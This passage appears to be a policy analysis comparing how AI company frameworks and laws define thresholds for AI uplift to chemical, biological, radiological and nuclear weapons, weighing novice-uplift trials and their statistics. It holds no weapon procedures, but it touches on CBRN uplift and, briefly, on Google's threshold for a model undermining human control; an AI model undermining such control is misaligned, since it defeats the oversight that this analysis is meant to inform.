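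With many measures, some will pass that test by luck. If a useless model is tested on 20 independent measures, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Gupta and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the threshold for each would be 0.25%.

A difference is practically significant if it is large enough to matter. In a study of a million people, a gain of a tenth of a point could be statistically significant but trivial. The researchers required a gain of at least 10% of the scale, which is one point on an 11-point scale or ten percentage points on a probability estimate.

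A model gives material uplift in a field if at least one measure passes both tests for both new and revised plans.

Amazon's threshold is low in one respect, because a large enough gain at a single stage of the plan meets it. But ten percentage points is a large increase in the chance of a mass-casualty attack. The earlier example of a rise from 1% to 3% would fall far short, and the 0.2-point limit in the first section's example is one-fiftieth of Amazon's figure.

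The rule also compares averages. Suppose a model makes no difference to 19 novices in 20 but raises the twentieth's chance of success from 5% to 95%. The average rises by 4.5 points, so under the rule the uplift is not material, even though one novice in twenty is now very likely to succeed.

Requiring uplift in both comparisons seems unnecessary. An attacker who can write a good plan with the model does not also need the model to be good at revising plans. The requirement reduces false alarms, but the Bonferroni correction already does that.

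### One study, several answers

Amazon's threshold also mentions expert-level instruction and reliability, so the researchers wrote separate criteria for these. The table shows the results, with the pass mark for each criterion in brackets.

| Criterion | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Work with the model that experts rated expert-level or better (10%) | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
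| Plans whose authors received interactive technical instruction (70%) | 97.8% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Reliability: estimated chance of delivering the weapon or material | 11% (55%) | 7% (26%) | 23% (7%) | 8% (17%) |
| Reliability: estimated chance of mass casualties | 11% (3%) | 2.6% (4%) | 21% (2%) | Not assessed |

The model would have crossed a company's threshold in every field if the company had defined it as expert-level instruction, but in only one field under the material-uplift rule. The result also depends on the pass marks. The researchers chose 10% for expert-level instruction after talking to their experts. If they had chosen 20%, the model would have missed the mark in biology by one point.

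The chemical results show that different criteria can lead to very different conclusions. Experts rated 69% of the work as expert-level, yet people with the model did not write materially better plans than people with a search engine. Possible reasons are that the search engine was good enough for the task, that participants made poor use of good advice, or that the study was too small to detect an improvement.

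The instruction criterion is the least informative, because nearly any long conversation about chemistry would meet it. A conversation met it if one of the model's responses contained both an instructional word, such as "procedure", and a technical one, such as "gram".

The reliability marks come from records of how often past plots succeeded. Attackers used the weapon in 214 of 387 chemical plots (55%) but in only 3 of 42 radiological ones (7%), so the mark is lowest where attackers have usually failed. No field would have passed if the chemical mark of 55% had applied to all of them. Under the radiological marks of 7% and 2%, the chemical plans would have passed easily and the biological plans would have just reached the marks. This criterion also has no comparison group, so plans that would have been just as good without the model could meet it.

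The radiological field met all four criteria, as the paper requires for an overall finding of uplift. Yet the paper's summary of the study reads "Below threshold overall". Amazon's January report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), describes a Nemesys study that found "meaningful" uplift in the radiological field, but the report also concludes that the model was below the overall CBRN threshold. This is probably the same study, although the January report mentions nearly 800 participants and the July paper does not name its model.

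That conclusion does not fit the framework, which refers to "a CBRN weapon". A radiological weapon is one, so crossing the threshold in one field should be enough. The practical effect may have been small, because Amazon added safeguards for radiological topics before release. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a further test. But a company that averages a dangerous result with three safer ones could miss a crossing in a field where nobody adds safeguards.

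The January report also shows that a test of the model alone can suggest the opposite conclusion. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on a difficult virology test, above the 22.1% average for expert virologists, but the Nemesys study put the model below the threshold for biology.

### Discrepancies in Amazon's paper

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, a total of 78, but its conclusion gives 67. The likely explanation is that the 11 radiological and 11 nuclear experts were the same people, since the paper reports that those panels largely overlapped. The groups also add up to 531 participants instead of 527, a difference too small to affect the findings.

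A note under the results table gives 70% as the mark for reliability, which is almost certainly a mistake. The method description uses that figure for interactive instruction, and the passes and failures in the table match the historical marks. A reader who took the note literally would conclude that no field came close to being reliable.

The radiological result may not meet the paper's own rule, which requires material gains for both new and revised plans. The results table marks the field as a pass, but the written results and the closing recommendations mention a significant gain only for new plans. Technical experts gave new radiological plans an average 28% chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 17% for revised ones, which suggests that the model was less useful for revision. If the revised plans did not improve enough, the model gave no material uplift in any field under that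 rule.

Amazon was still right to add safeguards, because a strong result in one comparison is reason enough. The doubt is an argument against requiring one in both.

### Putting novices in a laboratory

Amazon's participants wrote plans, and nobody tried to carry them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published trial of hands-on work, the 153-participant trial mentioned in the first section. The research organisation Active Site ran it with funding from Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum. The funders advised on the design but did not control it.

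Participants had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most were undergraduates, and nobody taught them the techniques. They spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working with a harmless virus on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

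The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%).

Other measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%.

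That last gap, 17 percentage points, would easily pass Amazon's test of size. It would also pass an ordinary significance test, because the probability of a gap at least that large if AI made no difference (the p-value) was 0.025. But the researchers compared four tasks, and a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons would require a p-value of 0.0125 or less. So whether the result counts as material depends on how strictly a company corrects for multiple comparisons.

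The trial is some evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not enable novices to "reliably produce" a weapon, as Amazon's threshold requires. About 95% of the people with AI failed to complete even a simplified version of part of the work, though a real attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks. The extra progress matters more for a threshold such as "significantly help", and the trial does not settle whether the models met that one. It could not test deployment, and it excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would also have to do.

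### What a non-significant result leaves open

A finding of "no significant difference" does not establish that there was no difference. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports such a finding and concludes that it gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". How much confidence it gives depends on what counts as large.

Hong and colleagues estimated that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks as people without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI was 6.6%, this interval means the rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The upper end is a gain of nearly 11 percentage points, enough to count as practically significant under Amazon's rule.

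The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rate they observed, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

A company in that position can learn little from being told only that a result was "non-significant". Suppose its managers think it equally likely that a model doubles the odds and that it has no effect. A non-significant result has a 64% chance in the first case and about 95% in the second, so learning only that the result was not significant should lower their estimate that the model doubles the odds from 50% to about 40%. The actual counts are stronger evidence against a doubling, since the AI group had fewer successes, but they are small, at four and five people.

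After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers also chose a statistical model to combine all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

Amazon's negative findings have the same weakness. Suppose the study used 20 measures, each with a standard deviation (how widely scores vary) of 20 points, and compared 45 people who had the model with 90 who did not. If the model truly added ten points, the corrected test would miss it about 60% of the time, even before the researchers checked the revised plans. A company whose study finds no material uplift should therefore also publish the confidence interval. If the interval includes gains above the threshold, the study has not ruled out that the model crosses it.

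### Better answers on paper

Trials of written work have found much larger effects. The figure of 4.7 times the odds, mentioned in the first section, comes from a study in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). People without expertise wrote instructions for recovering a virus, some using leading AI models and others with only the internet. The institute rated the instructions' feasibility on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It checked the scale by testing some AI-written protocols in a laboratory.

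The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the institute did not publish the success rates, the number of participants or the models' names. As the example in the first section implies, the gain would pass Amazon's test of size if the internet group's success rate (the base rate) was 10%, but not if it was 1%.

The institute also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But the heavier users may have been more determined. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

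*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Those with AI could use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had scientific and programming experience, did the longer tasks.

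AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of odds. The gain of 12 percentage points is above Amazon's 10%. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it scored 5.1%, and experts with internet access scored 22.2%.

AI gave no benefit on one set of problems. All participants in that set received a published paper explaining the central method, and those without AI scored 58.2%, slightly more than the 53.4% for those with it. The researchers think the paper had already supplied much of what AI would have provided. Errors in the instructions and some refusals by the models complicate this result, but it shows how strongly uplift can depend on what the comparison group already has.

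The models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Their scores may therefore understate what a model can do, which matters for thresholds based on model capability. The scores may also overstate what a person can produce and deploy, which is the concern of Amazon's threshold, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it.

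| Trial | What people did | Participants | Models | Main result | At least 10% of the scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Wrote attack plans | 527 | One unnamed Amazon model | Material uplift in one of four fields | Yes, in the radiological field |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory tasks | 153 | Mid-2025 | 6.6% without AI, 5.2% with it | No, but the interval includes it |
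| AI Security Institute | Wrote laboratory protocols | Not published | Released by October 2025 | 4.7 times the odds | Depends on the unpublished base rate |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems at a computer | 57 | 2025 | 5% without AI, 17% with it | Yes |

The results are compatible. In 2025, AI probably helped novices a good deal with finding and organising information, but much less with finishing laboratory work. Most thresholds concern making and using a weapon, so laboratory trials match their wording more closely than tests of finding information do. But laboratory trials are slow and expensive, and they can easily have too few participants.

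### Results that go out of date

The models in the laboratory trial were more than a year old by late 2026. Whether the result still holds depends on why AI did not help more. One explanation is that the work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work and cannot easily learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If tacit knowledge is the only reason, a model that gives better answers might not help much more.

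In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND offered another explanation after examining the participants' conversations with AI. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 are more accurate. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often made mistakes on the DNA assembly task. If bad advice was an important obstacle, newer models have removed part of it, but only another laboratory trial could show whether better advice leads to more completed work.

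Tacit knowledge may also be a weaker barrier than people assume. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and warns biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience to keep people safe.

Positive results are therefore more likely than negative ones to hold for later models. If novices gained 12 points on a set of problems with the models of 2025, they would probably gain at least as much with the more capable models of 2026, unless safeguards interfered. But if a 2025 trial found little uplift, a company cannot assume that a model it releases a year later will also provide little. Hong and colleagues caution that their findings may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

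A trial's result also does not translate directly into risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters overestimated the effect of AI in the laboratory trial, predicting success rates of 12% without it and 27% with it. They also predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. This is only a forecast, but it connects a trial result to a change in risk, which Amazon's 10% figure does not. If the forecasters are right, a company could use such figures to define "material" by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's method.

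## How one model would fare under each definition

Few definitions set a numerical threshold like Amazon's ten percentage points, so a company can know its model's test results and still not know whether the model has crossed a threshold. Applying every definition to one set of results shows where they differ and why. The comparison should also include Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have all revised their frameworks since the May 2025 versions mentioned earlier.

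### The current wording at Google, Meta and Microsoft

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has a critical level for CBRN weapons. A model reaches it if the help it gives attackers with low to medium resources would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" in Google's reference scenarios. A footnote defines the baseline as a world without generative AI. "Expected harm" is a term used in risk thresholds, but Google gives no figure for "severe" and does not describe the scenarios.

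The April version also added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. Google applies proportionate safeguards at this level. In October, Google assessed its newest model against the two CBRN levels separately in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

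Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from a list of outcomes. The outcome closest to the novice thresholds in other definitions is the spread of known "medium-impact" biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. A model is High risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario that leads to this outcome. It is Critical if releasing it could "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned release. It is also Critical if continued development alone could substantially contribute to such a scenario. Meta lists only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody can yet achieve at the same scale or cost, or with the same kind of attacker, without general-purpose AI.

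Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sorts models by whom they help. A model is High if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with a science or engineering education who wants to make and deliver a known CBRN threat. It is Critical if it "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person. Both levels have a separate test for experts who work on novel threats. When Microsoft assigns a level, it considers what the model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download.

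### Nine definitions side by side

The table applies the seven questions from the first section to each definition. If a company has several levels, its row uses the level that most closely describes a novice making a known weapon.

| Definition | Who gets the help | Harm | Baseline | How much help | Do safeguards count? | Who decides, and on what proof | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | Non-experts | CBRN weapons, no figure | None stated | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" | No | Nobody had to decide, because compute triggered the reports | Report to the government |
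| EU Act and Code | Malicious actors of any skill | CBRN attacks or accidents, no figure | Company's choice | Company's own measurable tier | Only when judging whether the risk is acceptable | Company, with a safety margin; the AI Office can challenge it | Assess, reduce and report the risk |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone | More than 50 people or $1 billion in one incident | Public information from sources other than AI models | "expert-level assistance" that could "materially contribute" | Not stated | Company; no standard of proof | Publish and follow a framework |
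| Anthropic, lower threshold | People with basic technical backgrounds | Catastrophic potential, no figure | Tools of 2023, in its tests | "significantly help" | No | Responsible Scaling Officer; has often acted on doubt | ASL-3 protections |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Tools of 2021 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | No | Company leaders; have sometimes acted on doubt | Safeguards before release |
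| Amazon | Non-experts | A CBRN weapon, no figure | Other public tools; no AI in its researchers' study | "material", or ten points in its researchers' rule | No | Senior executives; the researchers' rule requires statistical significance | Safeguards before release |
| Google, critical level | Attackers with low to medium resources | "severe scale", no figure | No generative AI | Enough to add severe expected harm | No | Internal governance body; early alerts | Safeguards and a written safety case |
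| Meta, High | People with low or moderate skill | Known medium-impact weapons, no figure | No general-purpose AI | "substantially contribute" | No | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk; tests meant to show that risk is absent | Safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate |
| Microsoft, High | People with a science or engineering education | A known CBRN threat, no figure | Today's tools, including open-weight models | "meaningful uplift" | Not in the first rating, but in a second | Executive officers; no standard of proof | Review, and safeguards that bring the rating down to medium |

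Microsoft rates a model before and after adding safeguards. The same model could be High in one rating and Low in the other, so readers need to know which rating Microsoft is reporting.

### Who uses the phrase "lowering barriers"

President Biden's order and the G7 code both used the phrase on 30 October 2023, the order with "substantially" and the code with no adverb. China's 2024 framework described the weapons risk in nearly the same terms, and the EU's Code used the phrase with "significantly" in 2025. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to comply with the Code, repeats the Code's wording for both CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum also uses the phrase for both.

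Microsoft's definition for weapons refers to lowering barriers, while Meta uses "substantially lowers the barrier" only for cyberattacks. OpenAI's document for regulators has a tier for models that lower barriers for experts. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum recorded that Anthropic's higher threshold included a "dramatic reduction in technical barriers" for state programmes, but the current version does not. California's law, Amazon's threshold and Google's critical levels do not use this wording.

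Microsoft, OpenAI and the EU's Code all refer to lowering barriers, but they don't share a threshold. A model reaches Microsoft's highest level if it lowers barriers for an unskilled person, but only OpenAI's lowest tier if it lowers them for an expert. The EU's Code uses the phrase to describe a subject that every signatory must investigate.

One of the sample cyber tiers in METR's template has a numerical threshold. It begins when a model can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR says this ability would significantly reduce the barriers to sophisticated attacks. METR offers the tier as an illustration and does not recommend that companies adopt it.

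### An invented model

Suppose a company trains Model X with 3 × 10^25 operations. The company then asks novices with some college science to complete a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a necessary stage of making a known pathogen. They succeed 3% of the time with the tools available in 2021, 5% with today's public tools, including rival chatbots, and 9% with both today's public tools and Model X. Experts rate 30% of Model X's answers as expert-level. These figures are invented, and for now we assume they have no sampling error.

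The success rate with Model X is 9%. That is three times the 3% rate with the tools of 2021, a gain of six percentage points, and 1.8 times the 5% rate with today's tools, a gain of four points. The trial has no figure for the tools of 2023, or for today's tools without AI, but both rates are presumably between 3% and 5%.

| Definition | Has Model X crossed? | What the company must do | Element that decides |
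|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | No clear answer | Nothing, because the compute is below 10^26 | Compute |
| EU Act and Code | Covered by the Act; the company's own tier decides the rest | Notify the Commission, then assess, reduce and report the risk | Compute, then the company's tier |
| California's SB 53 | Not a frontier model | Nothing for this model | Compute |
| Anthropic, lower threshold | No clear answer | ASL-3 protections if Anthropic cannot dismiss the risk | Amount of help and standard of proof |
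| OpenAI, High | No clear answer | Safeguards before release if OpenAI rates it High | Amount of help |
| Amazon | No, under the ten-point rule | Nothing under this threshold | Amount of help |
| Google, critical level | No clear answer | Safeguards and a safety case if critical, proportionate safeguards if only tracked | Size of the harm |
| Meta, High | No clear answer for High; probably not Critical | Safeguards before release if High | Amount of help |
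| Microsoft, High | No clear answer | Review and safeguards if High or Critical | Actor and baseline |

#### The laws

The laws treat Model X differently only because of its compute, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 in Biden's order and in the laws of California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. The 9% does not affect whether these laws cover it. If the company had used ten times as much compute and got identical test results, California would have covered the model. AB 1 would cover Model X as it is. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal from June, would instead cover models that are capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and use revenue and spending to capture very large developers.

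California's definition of catastrophic risk would be hard to apply even if Model X met the compute threshold. Of every nine novices who succeed with Model X, four would have failed with today's tools and six would have failed with 2021 tools. Either share might count as a material contribution. The act also does not specify how many of a model's answers must be expert-level. A model that gives expert-level answers 30% of the time might give them at the steps where novices usually fail.

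#### The companies

Model X looks most dangerous when measured against OpenAI's baseline. It is defensible to read the model as either meeting or missing OpenAI's threshold. A tripling sounds like "meaningful" assistance, but the threshold also requires that the help "enables" novices to create a threat, and 91% of them still fail at one stage.

Anthropic's text is no clearer. In 2025 the company looked for written plans that scored 2.8 times as high with the model as without it. If it applied the same ratio to success rates, Model X would meet the definition only if novices with 2023 tools succeeded less than about 3.2% of the time. A difference of a fraction of a percentage point in that baseline could then change the result. Anthropic now compares a new model's general abilities with those of Claude Opus 4, so it might apply the protections without deciding whether Model X meets the definition.

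Amazon's researchers give the clearest answer. The largest possible gain is six points, which is less than ten. Model X easily passes their 10% mark for expert-level answers, but it cannot reach the 26% mark for delivering a biological weapon, because at most 9% of novices complete one necessary stage.

Applying Google's definition requires facts that no laboratory trial can provide. If novices made five attempts a year, each successful attack killed 1,000 people, and everyone who completed the test task went on to attack successfully, Model X would add 5 × 0.06 × 1,000 = 300 expected deaths a year. If only one in a hundred of those who completed the task went on to attack successfully, it would add three. Google might consider 300 deaths a year severe and three significant, or it might not. It publishes no numerical threshold for either term.

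If a few novices already succeed without AI, Model X does not "uniquely enable" the outcome in Meta's sense. It is unclear whether the model "substantially contributes" to it. A strict reader could even argue that the outcome is not "net new", since some novices already achieve it, although Meta could answer that three times as many successful attackers is a new scale.

Under Microsoft's definition, the model's level depends on whether the novices' college science counts as a science education. If it does, the model may be High, depending on whether four points is "meaningful". If it doesn't, the novices are low-skilled. Only the Critical level mentions low-skilled people, so the scheme has no obvious level for a model that gives them real but modest help.

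### Rival models in the baseline

Novices have gained six points since 2021. Two of those points came before Model X, from newer public tools, including rival chatbots. OpenAI's comparison includes those two points, but Microsoft's does not.

Critics of Microsoft's approach worry about the "risk creep" described earlier, in which many small gains add up without any company crossing a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 rating of twelve companies, found that several measure risk relative to competitors and warned that these companies could weaken their standards together over time.

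A good reply, for a single release, is that if anyone can already download an unprotected model that raises novices' success to 9%, keeping Model X off the market will prevent few attacks and deprive honest users of a useful product. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed year may become too inflexible as the overall risk changes.

That reply justifies a decision to release, but it doesn't make the model less capable. It also becomes circular if two companies use it, since each could justify its weak filters by pointing to the other's, and both would be right about the marginal risk.

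It is better to use a fixed baseline to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and to consider rival models only when deciding what to do about it. Google and OpenAI both separate these decisions. Google's critical level doesn't depend on what other AI models can do, but when Google judges the remaining risk, it may conclude that a release adds little risk because a similar public model has weaker safeguards. Microsoft instead considers open-weight models when it assigns the level, so an unchanged model's rating could fall because other companies' models had improved.

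Under Google's method, the company could still gradually weaken its safeguards while continuing to declare crossings. OpenAI promises to announce any such relaxation. Google makes no such promise in its framework, and the framework also allows lower security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker protection. But under both policies a crossing stays on the record, so regulators can ask about it.

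### When the evidence leaves doubt

Real trials have sampling error. Suppose 5 of only 100 people succeeded with today's tools, and 9 of another 100 succeeded with Model X added. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −3 to 11 points. Under a ten-point rule, a company that waits for proof would treat the threshold as uncrossed, while one that applies a rule-out standard would treat it as crossed because the interval includes gains above ten points.

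The case for the rule-out standard is that a lack of needed safeguards could contribute to a pandemic, while unneeded safeguards only annoy customers and block some legitimate research. Tests also tend to miss some of what a model can do. Google calls for conservative tests because other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do.

The objection is that the rule makes thresholds meaningless, because no test can show that a highly capable model would never help a novice. Every new model therefore ends up over the threshold, and the public can't tell a dangerous model from one with inconclusive results. Anthropic's experience supports part of this objection. Its lower threshold now works largely as a comparison with Opus 4, which shows little about how much a particular model would help with a weapon.

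But the objection applies mainly to thresholds without a number. If the true gain is four points, a trial with about 280 people in each group would have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of ten. Showing that the gain was above zero would take more people, about 630 in each group. No trial, however large, could rule out "significant help", because nobody has said what result would count as insignificant. A company that wants to use the rule-out standard should therefore publish the result that would clear a model.

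Meta has a workable version for cyberattacks. It first gives the model ten tries at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model succeeds on fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates it High and does not release it in that form until harder tests are complete. This screen is stricter than it looks, because if all the challenges were equally hard and the tries independent, a model that succeeded on about 13% of its tries would reach 75% (1 − 0.87^10 is about 0.75).

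Google goes further and makes uncertainty part of a definition. A model reaches Google's tracked level for stealth and awareness of its own situation if, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Two companies with identical models could therefore reach different answers because one had run better tests. This is tolerable because the main duty is to assess the risk periodically and add safeguards if necessary.

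METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies it compared. If a trial too small to rule out a dangerous capability can halt a company's main project, the company's managers have a strong reason to redefine the threshold or drop the promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The rule-out standard suits safeguards that a company can tolerate applying by mistake, but using it to trigger a halt requires a quick way to get better evidence.

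### Adjectives or numbers

The December 2025 rating scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which the raters blamed on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" used without measurable conditions. They concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept them.

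Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about cyberattacks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They want thresholds to be quantitative even when the numbers are uncertain, "so that we know when we are approaching them". They propose calculating the numbers with a Bayesian network, which links quantities so that the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. In a network for phishing, for example, the quality of AI-written messages might affect the chance that a victim replies, which affects the expected losses. When new evidence changes one estimate, the network updates the rest.

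Companies respond that the science isn't mature enough for fixed numerical thresholds. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as offering "important flexibility across different models and contexts". The Frontier Model Forum says cyber thresholds are inherently hard to set because an ability that is advanced today may become routine defensive practice, and because attackers and defenders use the same skills.

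Meta's revisions show that precise wording goes out of date. Its 2025 cyber threshold, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce, concerned a fully patched network with the best available security. The current version refers to security "typical for that class of environment". This is partly an improvement, since many real victims do not follow best practice and a model may be able to attack them before it can attack well-defended networks. But an outsider can check whether a network was fully patched more easily than whether its security was typical.

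Numerical thresholds also have drawbacks. Developers can train a model to do well or badly on a known test, and a score can become meaningless once every model passes. A threshold of ten points also treats 9.9 and 10.1 differently for no good reason. The rating is limited too, because it measures what companies write rather than what they do, and the raters acknowledge that their scoring involved judgement.

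Model X supports the critics on the main point. Its success rates are known exactly, yet nobody could predict from the published text how OpenAI or Microsoft would classify it. That uncertainty comes from the companies' failure to decide, or at least to publish, how much help is too much, not from the immaturity of the science.

Laws and policies could keep their broad descriptions of harm and add a test score, as Meta's cyber rules do. The score triggers further tests, and Meta can change it without rewriting the description. Meta's chemical and biological rules use numbers less usefully, because Meta has published a figure for how well the safeguards must work but none for how much help from a model makes them necessary. As an illustration, Meta would require a model above the moderate level to refuse or safely handle at least 80% of the requests in a biological-weapons test, and 40% when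 testers use known attacks on its safeguards.

Vaguely worded duties cause a similar problem. In its earlier framework, Meta promised to "stop development" of a critical model whose risk it could not reduce. The current text allows development to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The practical result may be the same, but the new condition is harder for outsiders to check than a stop, because only Meta can judge what it finds acceptable.

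### One definition for the law and another for the company

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two sets of definitions. A footnote in Anthropic's policy limits "catastrophic risk" to the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths. Anthropic's compliance framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, both written with the law in mind, set a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths.

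The simplest reason is that the laws and the policies are meant to cover different things. California set its minimum at 50 casualties and the EU requires risk tiers for harmful manipulation, regardless of which risks a company considers most urgent. A developer that worries mainly about pandemics can use one document to comply with the laws and another to focus on the largest dangers.

Penalties probably matter too. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the developer's own framework, and according to the December 2025 rating, it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. A cautious lawyer would want the enforceable framework to include only promises the company is sure it can keep. The company can then set more ambitious goals in a separate voluntary policy, which it can revise without filing the changes with a regulator. Companies have a clear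 incentive to do this, though they do not give it as their reason.

Two documents from the same company can also differ in substance. Jackson and colleagues point out that Anthropic's compliance framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks that account for how novel, persistent and automated an attack is. They regard these tiers as useful additions to the criteria in Anthropic's main policy. Anyone who read only the main policy, which is better known, would miss them.

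Microsoft has kept a single framework, which is easier to follow than several documents. In February 2026 it aligned the framework's scope with the laws of the EU, California and New York. It would therefore screen Model X, which the EU's Act covers. Microsoft also added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of risks. The law names both, but the framework has no usable definition of either, because the appendix that should contain their thresholds describes only continuing research.

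A company that defines serious harm differently in two documents can accurately describe the same model in two ways. If the worst attack that Model X could plausibly support would kill 200 people, the harm would be catastrophic by the figures in OpenAI's legal framework but too small to be "severe" in its Preparedness Framework. A statement that the model poses no severe risk would be true under the Preparedness Framework, but a reader who had the legal framework in mind would misunderstand it.
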